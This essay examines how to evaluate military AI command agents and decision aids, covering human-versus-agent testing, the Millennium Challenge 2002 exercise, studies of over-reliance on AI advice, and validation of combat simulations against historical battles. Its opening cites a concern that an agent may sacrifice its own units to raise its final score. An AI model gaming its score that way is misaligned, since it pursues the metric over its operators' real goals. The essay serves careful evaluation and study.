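Goecks and colleagues state that trained agents can "significantly outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines". The comparisons with human and doctrine-based baselines used different simulators and different agents, though the two simulators shared one mission. Goecks and colleagues also ask how human-like such strategies need to be, and worry that an agent may sacrifice its own units for a higher final score.

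An agent's results against human opponents depend partly on those opponents' skill and preparation. Prophet won seven of eight games, which is compatible with a true win rate of anywhere from about 53 to 98 per cent, even if the games were independent. The result also applies only to players like those it faced. Brigade commanders might do better than students because they know more about war, or worse because they know less about the game.

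People also learn during a test. A team that loses its first few games may discover that the agent always sends its reserve towards the most conspicuous attack, and start staging diversions. If the agent wins eight of the first ten games and three of the last ten, its average of 55 per cent hides the most important finding, which is that its win rate fell as its opponents learned. Testers should therefore let the same people play repeatedly, show them replays of earlier games, and report how the win rate changes.

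Speed is another source of unfairness. An agent can send orders to 300 units at every step, while a human player has to click on them one by one. Goecks and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a program that reached the top level of StarCraft II, played under constraints like those on human professionals. A military tester might let the agent keep its speed, since faster command is one reason to want it. But the advantage should count only to the extent that real radios could carry the orders and real crews could follow them. A sensible test would run the agent both with and without a limit on how fast it can give orders, to find out how much of its success comes from better decisions.

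### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even a skilled human opposing team provides a poor test if the organisers do not let it fight. The best-documented case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with the help of better information. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 people took part from 25 locations. The exercise staff linked 42 simulations, and about 80 per cent of the forces existed only in the computers, as SIGNAL's *Tactical Concepts Come to Life* reports.

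Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, the opposing force, in a fictional 2007 war in the Gulf. He expected Blue, the American side, to listen to his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved more ships into the Gulf, he struck first with aircraft, boats and missiles.

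Van Riper described what followed in a secret report that August, the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A former naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships, but the exercise controllers ruled that it had lost only four ships, none of either kind. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum fleet Blue needed to continue.

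A fault in the way the models were linked did help Red, because it stopped Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer repeated his assessment without any hits from those missiles and found that this would have saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam. This was a good way to handle the fault, because it removed the doubtful hits and kept the rest of the result. The controllers instead replaced the result with one that suited the schedule.

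Van Riper listed the other limits on his force and rated how much each would affect an assessment of the concepts. The main ones were:

| Limit on Red | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|
| No large attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Significant |
| No interference with Blue's deployment before the exercise began | Moderate |
| No chemical weapons | Significant |
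| Controllers direct Red's forces from 29 July | Very significant |
| Red's troops on two islands surrender by script | Moderate alone, very significant together with the other scripting |

On 29 July, the controllers told Red's surviving air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and attack them. If that failed, they planned to turn the units off so that Blue's airborne landing could go ahead. In August, when Blue could not find the Red commander, they scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him. A command agent playing Blue would have received credit for suppressing the air defences and finding the enemy leader, although the controllers had helped it do both. Van Riper concluded that the exercise was useful only as training and could not support claims about the concepts.

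He was the losing commander, and the National Security Archive (2024) reports that the Pentagon took eleven years to answer the request that led to the partial release of his account. The organisers' defence is also partly reasonable. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing, General Kernan of Joint Forces Command said that the opposing force was "freethinking" but "not unconstrained". Real troops were taking part, other operations needed their ships and aircraft, and nobody could keep paratroopers waiting for weeks while Blue recovered from a lost battle. He also did not call every idea a success, as only two of the four main concepts went forward and the other two needed more work.

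Kernan's argument justifies resetting a battle so that the troops can practise a landing, but not counting that landing as evidence that Blue would have reached the beach. An honest report would record both that Blue lost much of its fleet and that it later landed after the controllers had restored the fleet and weakened the defences.

The practical excuse largely disappears in a fully simulated test because, as Kernan observed, icons on a screen are much easier to reset than live forces. A tester can let Red win, save the replay, and start another game from any point. However, the software in 31006 allows directors to pause a game and change its settings, so testers need to log each intervention and keep the result that preceded it.

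Some limits on Red are legitimate because a real enemy also has limits and can fire only the missiles it owns. Van Riper's team had to justify its weapons in detail before the exercise. The organisers should write down such limits, and the reasons for them, before the first game.

Evaluators who are unsure about a limit on Red can treat it as a factor in the experiment and run the battles in the artificial combat society with and without it. If an agent holds the river crossing in 60 battles out of 100 when Red may attack only by day, and in 35 when Red may also attack at night, the limit raised the agent's success rate by 25 percentage points. The organisers of Millennium Challenge could not run their exercise twice to make this comparison.

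## Testing a decision aid together with its human users

Testers can score a command agent on its own, because its orders go straight to the units. A decision aid only gives advice, and its effect on a battle depends on what the commander and staff do with it. They may ignore a good plan, or carry out a bad one that they would never have thought of themselves. Since the PLA's official line is that a human commander makes the final decision, testers should evaluate the headquarters as it uses the aid.

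A US Air Force experiment in 2025, called DASH 3, shows how a test can miss how well people and software perform together. Seven development teams brought tools that propose courses of action, such as several routes for a bomber and the aircraft needed to support each one. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, 48 per cent of which were viable. The tools could produce options in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, though a typical tool presumably did worse. Henley gives no separate score for people using the software, although the air force intends humans to keep making the final decisions.

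### People alone, the aid alone, and both together

An evaluator needs to measure how well people do alone, how well the aid does alone, and how well people do with the aid. The third result can then be compared with the first to see whether the aid improved anything, and with the second to see whether the people did. The second comparison is needed because a staff with an aid might beat an unaided staff and still do worse than the software would have done alone.

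An officer who has defended a river crossing will remember where the enemy came from, so repeating the battle with the same officer isn't a fair comparison. Testers can instead prepare two crossings of similar difficulty on different maps. Each staff defends both, with half using the aid only at the first crossing and the other half only at the second. Testers can score the aid alone by carrying out its top recommendation unchanged.

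The artificial combat society simulates the enemy, the subordinate units and the consequences of the staff's decisions. It can also help testers judge decision quality, because they can run each plan many times and separate a good plan from a lucky one. Military experts should also score the plans, without knowing which staffs had the decision aid.

Testers should measure time from when a report arrives until an order is issued, including the minutes spent checking the aid's advice. In the earlier DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a staff could read. Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings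 on six scales, such as mental demand and time pressure.

Users can trust a decision aid too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure misplaced trust, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both by asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Among the cases where the two answers differ, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that users switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they do not switch to. An aid that mostly echoes its commander's views would produce few such cases, so testers should also report how often they occur.

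An aid that is right 85 per cent of the time will make only about three mistakes in 20 decisions, too few to measure over-reliance well. Testers therefore need to plant some wrong advice that resembles the aid's real mistakes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans AI produced quickly in an Air Force experiment were wrong, and noted that subtle errors are harder for people to catch. For example, an officer is more likely to notice a plan that drives tanks into a deep river than one that sends 50-tonne tanks over a bridge built to carry 40 tonnes.

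### The COMPOEX experiments

American researchers ran experiments with experienced planners in 2006 and 2007 as part of a programme called COMPOEX. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted software that would help soldiers, diplomats and aid officials plan interventions abroad, such as efforts to prevent a civil war. The software modelled a country's politics, economy and armed groups so that planners could simulate an action before recommending it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes four experiments, which differed considerably from one another.

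The first experiment, in May 2006, lasted two weeks and involved nine senior leaders and 30 staff and support personnel. Two teams used competing sets of software tools while a control team worked conventionally. They planned for three scenarios and rotated the tools after each, so that one strong team was less likely to make one set look better. Depending on the scenario, the control team identified 10 to 44 potential unfavourable effects of a plan, while teams with the software identified up to 313 significant effects. The programme kept only the more productive set of tools.

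However, the evaluators did not score the quality of the plans. A planner with a list of 313 effects may still miss the one that matters or lack the time to read the list.

In January 2007, ten planners tested the software's displays in two teams, one mostly military and the other mostly civilian. The displays helped less experienced planners answer questions as well as more experienced ones did. The military team delivered its reports on schedule, while the civilian team spent most of its time examining the problem from different angles and did not finish. If only one team had used the software, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a difference in training for an effect of the software.

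The third experiment took three days in March 2007 and focused on the planning tool. Ten retired leaders took part. Kott and colleagues found that the tool was at least as effective as traditional methods and did not increase workload on any of the six scales.

In the last and most ambitious experiment, in October 2007, 25 planners trained for a week and then planned for a real operation, in parallel with the staff that supported it. Experts at an earlier workshop had disagreed about what caused the conflict, so the researchers modelled both explanations and the planners tested their plans in each model. In less than ten days they examined more than 400 actions and combined 12 desired effects in one plan. A comparable staff without the software examined 150 actions and developed five effects in more than two months. The comparison was not controlled, so differences in experience or other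 duties could account for some of the gap.

The planners also answered 13 questions about their trust in the models. Their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, and Kott and colleagues conclude that the planners neither over-trusted nor distrusted the models. The ratings alone do not support this conclusion, because whether middling trust is too much or too little depends on how often the models are right, which the experiment did not establish. The experiment also could not show whether the plan would have worked, because the plan was hypothetical. Kott and colleagues also say that a team's composition and its members' experience strongly influence the results and are difficult to control.

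### When an aid makes its users worse

The aid's accuracy matters so much because people accept some of its wrong advice. In an invented example, officers working alone make the right decision 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the aid would have been right. With the aid, they accept 90 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. When they reject its advice, they use their own judgement, which is still right 70 per cent of the time.

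When the aid is right, the officers succeed in 97 per cent of cases (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7). When it is wrong, they succeed only if they reject the advice and then judge correctly, which happens in 28 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.7). If the aid is right 85 per cent of the time, the officers succeed in about 87 per cent of all cases (0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.28).

If decoys and jamming in war reduce the aid's accuracy to 50 per cent and the officers go on trusting it as before, they will be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is worse than if they had switched it off.

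| Aid's accuracy | Officers alone | Aid alone | Officers with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 94% |
| 85% | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| 61% | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 63% |

The aid stops being useful when its accuracy falls to about 61 per cent. To see where this figure comes from, let p be the aid's accuracy, h the officers' accuracy alone, a their acceptance of right advice and b their acceptance of wrong advice. The aid changes their success rate by

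p × a × (1 − h) − (1 − p) × b × h

The first term covers cases where correct advice prevents an officer's mistake, and the second covers cases where wrong advice misleads an officer who would have been right. The terms are equal when p = bh / (bh + a(1 − h)), which here is 0.42 / 0.69.

An army can lower the break-even point without improving the software. If training cut officers' acceptance of wrong advice from 60 to 30 per cent, and they still accepted right advice as often, the break-even point would fall to about 44 per cent. They would then be right about 73 per cent of the time with the degraded aid.

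Officers' unaided performance often differs between the battles the aid gets right and those it gets wrong, though it is convenient to assume otherwise. Officers and the aid may struggle with the same battles, for instance because the same decoy fools both. The aid then corrects officers less often when it is right and misleads them less often when it is wrong. Testers can check for this by recording the officers' own answers before showing them the advice.

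### What soldiers do with advice from AI

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in an earlier survey.

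In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. They counted cadets as following advice only if they changed their answer. The calculation uses 516 trials, which is about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

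Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the label did not indicate whether the advice was correct. An aid's good score in simulation might likewise lead officers to trust it in conditions the simulation did not cover.

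A much larger study found distrust of AI among soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the aid, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The study found no evidence that soldiers defer to machines, but approval rates do not show whether participants approved the right strikes.

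Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that advice made no detectable difference. They had 81 Australian officer cadets watch 12 short clips and decide whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips carried right or wrong labels imitating image-recognition software, and others had none. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves, which a staff officer choosing between two river crossings 50 kilometres away cannot do.

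Civilians have relied on wrong advice far more in some other tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. People overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they were right only about 64 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone. Changing the interface made them more trusting but no better at spotting mistakes. Their acceptance of right advice rose from 68 to 77 per cent, and their acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56 to 65 per cent.

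Expertise only partly protects users from wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and lay people AI suggestions about teaching. When a plain suggestion was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the lay people 76 per cent. A group without suggestions did better on the same questions, so the advice caused some of the errors, though others may have occurred because the questions were hard.

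*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a combined system passed to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but did not significantly improve it when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for any army that plans to have officers step in when the software is unsure, because officers most need to judge independently in those cases.

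The low acceptance rates among soldiers come from tasks in which they made quick judgements with much of the evidence on the screen. None of these studies followed a staff planning an operation over several hours, so an evaluator cannot safely assume that their acceptance rates apply to a brigade headquarters.

### The missing Chinese results

No known public Chinese study reports how often officers make the right decision with and without an AI aid. The closest lead is CW Pakistan's secondhand account of a March 2026 paper led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology, on an aid for battalion commanders. The aid uses language models and live data to pick out critical information and tactical gaps. It is reportedly already part of a command platform that can support battalion operations, but this does not show that it improves decisions.

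Other Chinese work covers parts of the problem. In *Research on intelligent mission planning system based on human-machine cognitive collaboration*, 田 and 郭 (2025) propose a planning system that would monitor its users' psychological state and adjust how it divides the work between human and machine. Both work at a PLA unit in Ningbo, and they report no test on people in their abstract. In *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, 张, 李 and 毛 (2026) describe a Rocket Force brigade whose crews train against an AI opponent. Software analyses the training data to show which crew reacted slowly and where coordination failed. The same records could help to evaluate a decision aid, but the brigade uses them to assess its crews.

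Kania describes PLA writers' concern about a "cocoon room effect", in which algorithms feed a commander increasingly uniform information until his picture of the battle shrinks. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology (Defense One, 2025). It proposed training them with deception scenarios so that they learn when to overrule the AI. An evaluator could use the same scenarios to measure whether the training works, and the human stage of CICC's standard 31007 would suit such a test.

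### Simulated officers as test users

Experiments with officers are slow and expensive. Decisions by the same officer also tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, 200 decisions, ten from each of 20 officers, provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. Simulated officers could try an aid under thousands of combinations of jamming, fatigue and enemy deception, including rare ones that no human trial would cover.

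A Chinese team has built one component of such an officer. *Assessment of commanders' situation awareness*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, presents a cognitive model that predicts how well naval commanders understand a situation, given their resistance to fatigue. The team reports that it outperforms an earlier model, and that heavy mental load and poor interfaces reduce commanders' awareness. Designers could use such a model to reject a confusing screen before testing it with real commanders.

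A simulated officer needs a rule for accepting advice, but that rule is what the evaluator is trying to learn. In the invented example, the officers accept 60 per cent of wrong advice, and the aid must be right 61 per cent of the time to break even. If they accepted only 10 per cent, which is closer to the West Point cadets' rate, the break-even accuracy would be 21 per cent. An aid with 50 per cent accuracy would look harmful in the first simulation and useful in the second, and more runs of either would not show which rate is right. A language model could supply the decisions instead of a fixed rate, but such models imitate people unreliably even without an aid.

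Real users also change how much they trust an aid. After an aid sends a company into an ambush, its commander may reject everything it proposes for a week, including good advice. After a month without mistakes, he may stop checking its proposals. A simulated officer will behave this way only if the modeller knows how quickly trust falls and recovers.

Simulated users are more useful when they accept advice at rates measured in real people. An evaluator could measure how 40 officers respond to right and wrong advice, build simulated users from their decisions, and use them to search for the conditions in which the aid does the most harm. The evaluator should then test a second group of officers in those conditions. If the simulated users accept wrong advice 50 per cent of the time under heavy jamming but the officers accept it 80 per cent of the time, the evaluator should trust the officers'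 results and correct the simulated users.

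## Checking the simulated war against real evidence

Real officers can show where a simulated officer goes wrong, but no army can stage a war to check the rest of an artificial combat society. Evaluators therefore have to check the society in parts, using whatever evidence exists for each. That evidence is fairly good for guns and radios but poor for commanders, whose decisions matter most in a test of command software.

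### From program logic to whole campaigns

| What to check | Available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program logic | Code review, and small cases with known answers | A correct program can carry out a false theory |
| Physical effects | Firing ranges, radio and sensor trials | Nobody shoots back on a range |
| Unit behaviour | Exercises with instruments on troops and vehicles | Soldiers don't fear for their lives, and the enemy's units are absent |
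| Command behaviour | Time-stamped orders, interviews, military history | Few commanders, and almost none with experience of a large war |
| Campaign outcomes | Past wars | Each happened once, with older weapons |

Verification means checking the program logic. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on computer simulation, divides it into code verification, which looks for programming mistakes, and calculation verification, which checks whether the computer's approximate arithmetic is close enough to the exact solution. For example, if a program calculates losses once per simulated day, soldiers hit at dawn keep shooting until midnight. A tester can find this error by rerunning the battle in hourly steps and seeing whether the result changes.

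The other four rows of the table concern validation, which the same paper divides into three tasks. The tester measures the model's accuracy against experiments, estimates how accurate it will be under the conditions of its intended use, and decides whether that is accurate enough. The second task is usually the difficult one for combat models. Testers can measure a tank crew's hit rate at 2,000 metres on a firing range on a calm morning, but to test a command agent they need the hit rate of a frightened crew in smoke, and they have to guess how much the two differ.

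Modellers have to guess much more about command behaviour. Exercises can show how long a Chinese battalion takes to cross a river, but there is very little evidence of how a Chinese corps commander would react when his flank collapses. China's last war was 47 years ago, and the army that fought it had no digital networks. Ukraine and other recent wars offer good evidence about drones and jamming, but much less about how PLA officers, or the PLA's likely opponents, would make decisions.

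Expert review can cover every level with little effort. Officers watch simulated battles and say whether anything looks wrong. This was the main check on realism in the South Korean study of infantry delays. But the officers judge realism by the same doctrine and exercises that the modellers used, so they may share the modellers' mistakes.

A combat model can give wrong results even when its components are accurate. The National Academies' *Creating and Improving Intellectual and Technological Infrastructure for M&S* (1997) describes American attempts to feed results from detailed combat models into coarser ones as mostly disappointing. The detailed models often predicted losses and rates of advance far above anything observed in real operations, presumably because they left out delays and other friction. For example, a company might lose 10 per cent of its strength in one hour of fighting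 and then spend the rest of the day preparing for the next fight. A model that applies this correct hourly rate to all twelve hours of daylight will predict a 72 per cent loss by evening (1 − 0.9¹²).

Commanders also break off fights when their losses are too high, as the National Academies point out. Commanders' decisions help determine the casualties, so a modeller can't validate casualty rates first and add the commanders later.

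### Two laws that fit the same battle

Suppose a modeller has a good record of one battle, in which Blue's 1,000 soldiers destroyed Red's 800 and had 600 left. Lanchester proposed two simple laws that could explain this result.

The one met earlier, in which a side's losses depend on the number of enemies shooting at it, is called the square law. If the two sides' soldiers may differ in skill, its equations are:

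dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Here B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers, and b and r are the effectiveness of each Blue and Red soldier. Dividing the first equation by the second gives bB dB = rR dR, so bB² − rR² stays constant. It was b × 1,000² − r × 800² at the start and b × 600² at the end. Setting these equal gives 640,000b = 640,000r, so b = r, and the modeller concludes that the two sides' soldiers were equally effective.

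Under the linear law, losses depend on the numbers on both sides. This suits soldiers who fire into an area without picking targets, since they hit more people when more people are there:

dB/dt = −rBR and dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing Blue's loss rate by Red's gives dB/dR = r/b, so the two sides lose soldiers in a fixed ratio. Blue lost 400 and Red lost 800, so b = 2r, and the modeller concludes that each Blue soldier was twice as effective as each Red one.

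Both versions reproduce the battle exactly, but they predict different winners if Red next brings 1,200 soldiers against Blue's 1,000. With b = r, the square law keeps R² − B² constant at 1,200² − 1,000², or 440,000, so Red wins with √440,000, or about 663, soldiers left. Under the linear law, Blue still loses one soldier for every two that Red loses, so Blue loses 600 while destroying all 1,200 of Red's soldiers and wins with 400 left.

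The linear and square laws predict different winners whenever Red has between 1,000 and 2,000 soldiers. A command agent trained under the linear law would attack the 1,200 soldiers and score highly, but under the square law the same order would destroy the agent's force. The final numbers from the first battle, even if recorded accurately, cannot show which agent to trust.

A report from the middle of the first battle might help distinguish the square law from the linear law. When Red was down to 400 soldiers, Blue should have had about 721 left under the square law and 800 under the linear law. This is one reason researchers who test these laws look for battles with daily records.

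### Kursk, the Ardennes and Iwo Jima

The battle of Kursk, between Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1943, is one of the best-documented battles. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) combined each side's men, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into a single daily strength and looked for the law that best matched the daily losses. He also tested a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

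The result depended heavily on which units Dinges counted. For units that were fighting, the linear law accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in daily losses, the logarithmic law for 54 per cent and the square law for 29 per cent. The fits were considerably worse when he included idle units. Even the 62 per cent figure overstates how well the linear law would predict losses, because Dinges fitted and tested it on the same two weeks of fighting.

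A law fitted to one battle has failed to fit another. Dinges recounts that a Turkish officer named Turkes took the values earlier researchers had found for the Ardennes, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944–45, and found that they did not fit Kursk.

Researchers disagreed about how well Lanchester's laws fit the Ardennes campaign. Jerome Bracken used 10 of the 33 days of data and found that the linear law fitted best. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain the disagreement in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. Many versions of the equations fit the two battles about equally well, so small choices about the data determine which fits best, and none of the basic laws fits particularly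 well.

The square law's best result comes from the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in 1945. J. H. Engel reported in 1954 that the law matched the battle well. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work and found that the law accounts for 99.4 per cent of the variation in American strength. However, the linear law accounts for 90 per cent and the logarithmic law for 94 per cent, and many other versions exceed 99 per cent.

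These figures are high partly because of what Engel and Stymfal measured. They compared the number of American troops still in action each day, a smooth curve that many equations can fit, whereas Dinges compared daily losses, which fluctuate more. Engel and Stymfal also had no daily count of Japanese troops, so they calculated it from the equations. Stymfal's estimates of a Japanese soldier's effectiveness, calculated from each day's figures, varied widely and tended to fall over the battle, although under the law it should stay constant.

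The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine historical tests, none of which established the square law for ground combat, and rejects the equations outright. The institute, an American organisation that compiles combat data, owns a rival model, so it has some interest in that verdict. Hartley and Helmbold's *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (1995) is more cautious, regarding the law as neither proved nor disproved. Data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit the square law when treated as one battle. They did fit when treated as three successive battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but a model of three battles with constant daily casualties fitted just as well.

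An artificial combat society may contain thousands of rules instead of two equations. If researchers cannot use the best-documented battles of the twentieth century to choose between three short formulas, a good match to one battle is weak evidence that all those rules are right.

### Testing whole models against history

The US Army's Center for Army Analysis tested an entire campaign model by running the Ardennes campaign 16 times, with different random numbers each time and simulated commanders making the decisions. Reinforcements became available on their historical dates and went to the sectors where they had really fought, which made the test much easier.

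After eight days, the simulated German advance had produced a bulge much like the real one, with a similar spike towards Namur. Total American and British casualties were about 12 per cent too high, and German casualties about 44 per cent too high. Simulated German tank losses were almost double the real ones.

The 12 per cent figure makes the simulation look more accurate than it was, because errors in the types of casualty partly cancelled out in the total. Outside three exceptional days, the simulated shares of American and British casualties who were killed or wounded were each almost twice the real ones, while the share captured or missing was only about a third of the real figure. The Allies also lost 195 guns in the real campaign and almost none in the simulated one, because the model could not represent a sudden breakthrough that overruns the artillery.

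The most interesting error for testing command software came in the second half, when the simulated Allies drove the Germans back much faster than the real Allies had. The analysts suspected that their automated commanders consistently exploited every success, while real commanders were uncertain and moved cautiously. They also thought that the basic movement rates might be too high. An agent that fought these simulated commanders would face a more efficient enemy than any in the historical record, which might make it too timid or skilled mainly at beating machines.

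Checking a model against campaign totals can also leave its underlying calculations untested. *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (The Dupuy Institute, 2019) reports that the army's model took its casualty calculations from two lower-level models, which nobody compared with the individual fights in the Ardennes. The analysts knew that adjusting the model to the Ardennes would prove little until they tried it on another campaign, and they planned to use Kursk. *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (Lawrence, 2019) reports that this test never took place.

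Christopher Lawrence heads the Dupuy Institute, whose models have an unusually long record of testing. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2017) reprints his account of that testing. In a 1979 test on 66 battles, the model predicted the right winner about 85 per cent of the time. Its rates of advance were off by 15 per cent, its casualties by up to 40 per cent and its tank losses by about 80 per cent. The tank error was so large because the researchers had entered all kinds of armoured vehicles but counted only tanks among the losses.

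Of those 66 battles, 35 came from the set on which the institute's predecessor had developed the model, so fewer than half were new to it. Also, if the attacker won 75 per cent of the battles, someone who always predicted a win for the attacker would come close to the model's 85 per cent. A stricter test in 1996 used 76 smaller battles, with no adjustments to the model beforehand, and the institute published the results. But before later tests on Kursk, the researchers raised the value for the armies' relative fighting quality from 2.5 to 3.0, partly because of an earlier test that included some of the same fighting.

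The model did well in the one war it was used to predict. In December 1990 Trevor Dupuy gave Congress the lowest public estimate of American casualties in the coming war with Iraq, and it proved the most accurate. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* contrasts it with the gross overestimates of the army's planners. One success could be luck, but a forecast made before the war is stronger evidence than a good match found afterwards. Still, a model of this kind takes the forces and their situation as given and calculates the result, so even a perfect record would not validate a simulated commander.

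Lawrence also says that most of the US Defense Department's combat models had never been validated at all. He was writing in 2010 and selling a competing product, but others describe the field in broadly the same way.

Some analysts object that history provides only one outcome, which may have been a fluke. The Dupuy Institute answers that one campaign contains hundreds of fights. Its Kursk data cover 192 fights, and its Ardennes data cover more than 2,000 days of combat by individual divisions. This answers the objection well for tests of how divisions fight in the Ardennes in winter, but less well for other wars, because the fights share the same armies, generals and weather. By the formula for repeated scenarios, if the correlation between 2,000 results from one campaign were only 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent results.

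### What Chinese authors ask of a model

Chinese writers on computational experiments accept the need for this kind of check. In a January 2026 sequel to their history of agent simulation, Xue and colleagues say that researchers may use an artificial society for experiments only after proving it consistent with the actual situation. They say researchers should adjust the model until its results match the statistical distribution of the real ones. This is stricter than Wang's older position that a model may behave differently from reality and still count as equivalent, though they repeat that idea a few lines later. The two positions are compatible if a model must first reproduce past events and may then diverge from them to explore events that have not happened.

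Xue and colleagues also recognise the problem that Lanchester's laws illustrate. They write that if several mechanisms can generate the same pattern, each is only a candidate explanation, and researchers have to look at individual behaviour to choose between them.

In their worked example about food delivery, a hundred simulated riders controlled by a language model worked an average of 4.05 hours a day, compared with 4.02 for real riders. The researchers then changed the number of orders and observed how intensely the simulated riders competed. The matching average is a reasonable start, but it does not show that simulated riders respond to a shortage of orders as real ones would. The real figures also came from Zomato, an Indian platform, while the study is mainly about Chinese platforms such as Meituan. Similarly, matching a brigade's average marching speed in peacetime would not show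 that a combat model can predict the brigade's movement after the enemy has destroyed half the bridges.

No known public Chinese study compares an artificial combat society with a past battle or a series of exercises in as much detail as the Ardennes test. The PLA could do much of this work without a new war. It could start the model from the opening position of an exercise that the modellers had never seen, run it a few hundred times, and check whether what actually happened falls within the range of results. New exercise data could then be used to correct the model. The test would cover only what happens in exercises, so it could check whether simulated battalions arrive on time but not whether they hold under fire.

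### Using a model that cannot predict

Defenders of combat simulation have a strong counterargument that a model can be useful without predicting anything. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, concedes that the central models of combat analysis are "arguably almost entirely unvalidated" and that most will never be validated. He argues that they still have legitimate uses if analysts keep to the logic each use allows. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, similarly point out that validation is fairly simple when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but that military planners often have neither.

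*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) proposes one such use, exploratory modelling, for difficult policy problems. Analysts run many plausible models, rather than looking for the single best one, to see which conclusions hold across them.

For example, if Blue's commander doesn't know which of Lanchester's laws describes the coming battle, the analyst can run both. Blue's 1,000 soldiers beat 900 Red soldiers and lose to 2,500 under either law, so in those cases the commander doesn't need to know which law applies. Against 1,200, the outcome depends on the law, so the analyst can tell the commander to find out whether Red's troops will pick out targets or fire into areas.

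The same approach can compare a command agent with a brigade's ordinary planning rules. Suppose the agent does better under 180 of 200 sets of assumptions about the enemy, the weather and the radios. Nobody knows how likely each set is, so this does not mean the agent has a 90 per cent chance of doing better in war. But if all 20 exceptions involve heavy jamming, the army has reason to be wary of the agent in those conditions.

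An evaluator can also bias the model against the agent. If the agent holds the river crossing against an enemy with perfect reconnaissance, it should also hold it against an enemy that sees less, assuming better reconnaissance makes the crossing harder to hold. This assumption is easier to defend than an exact estimate of how much the enemy will see.

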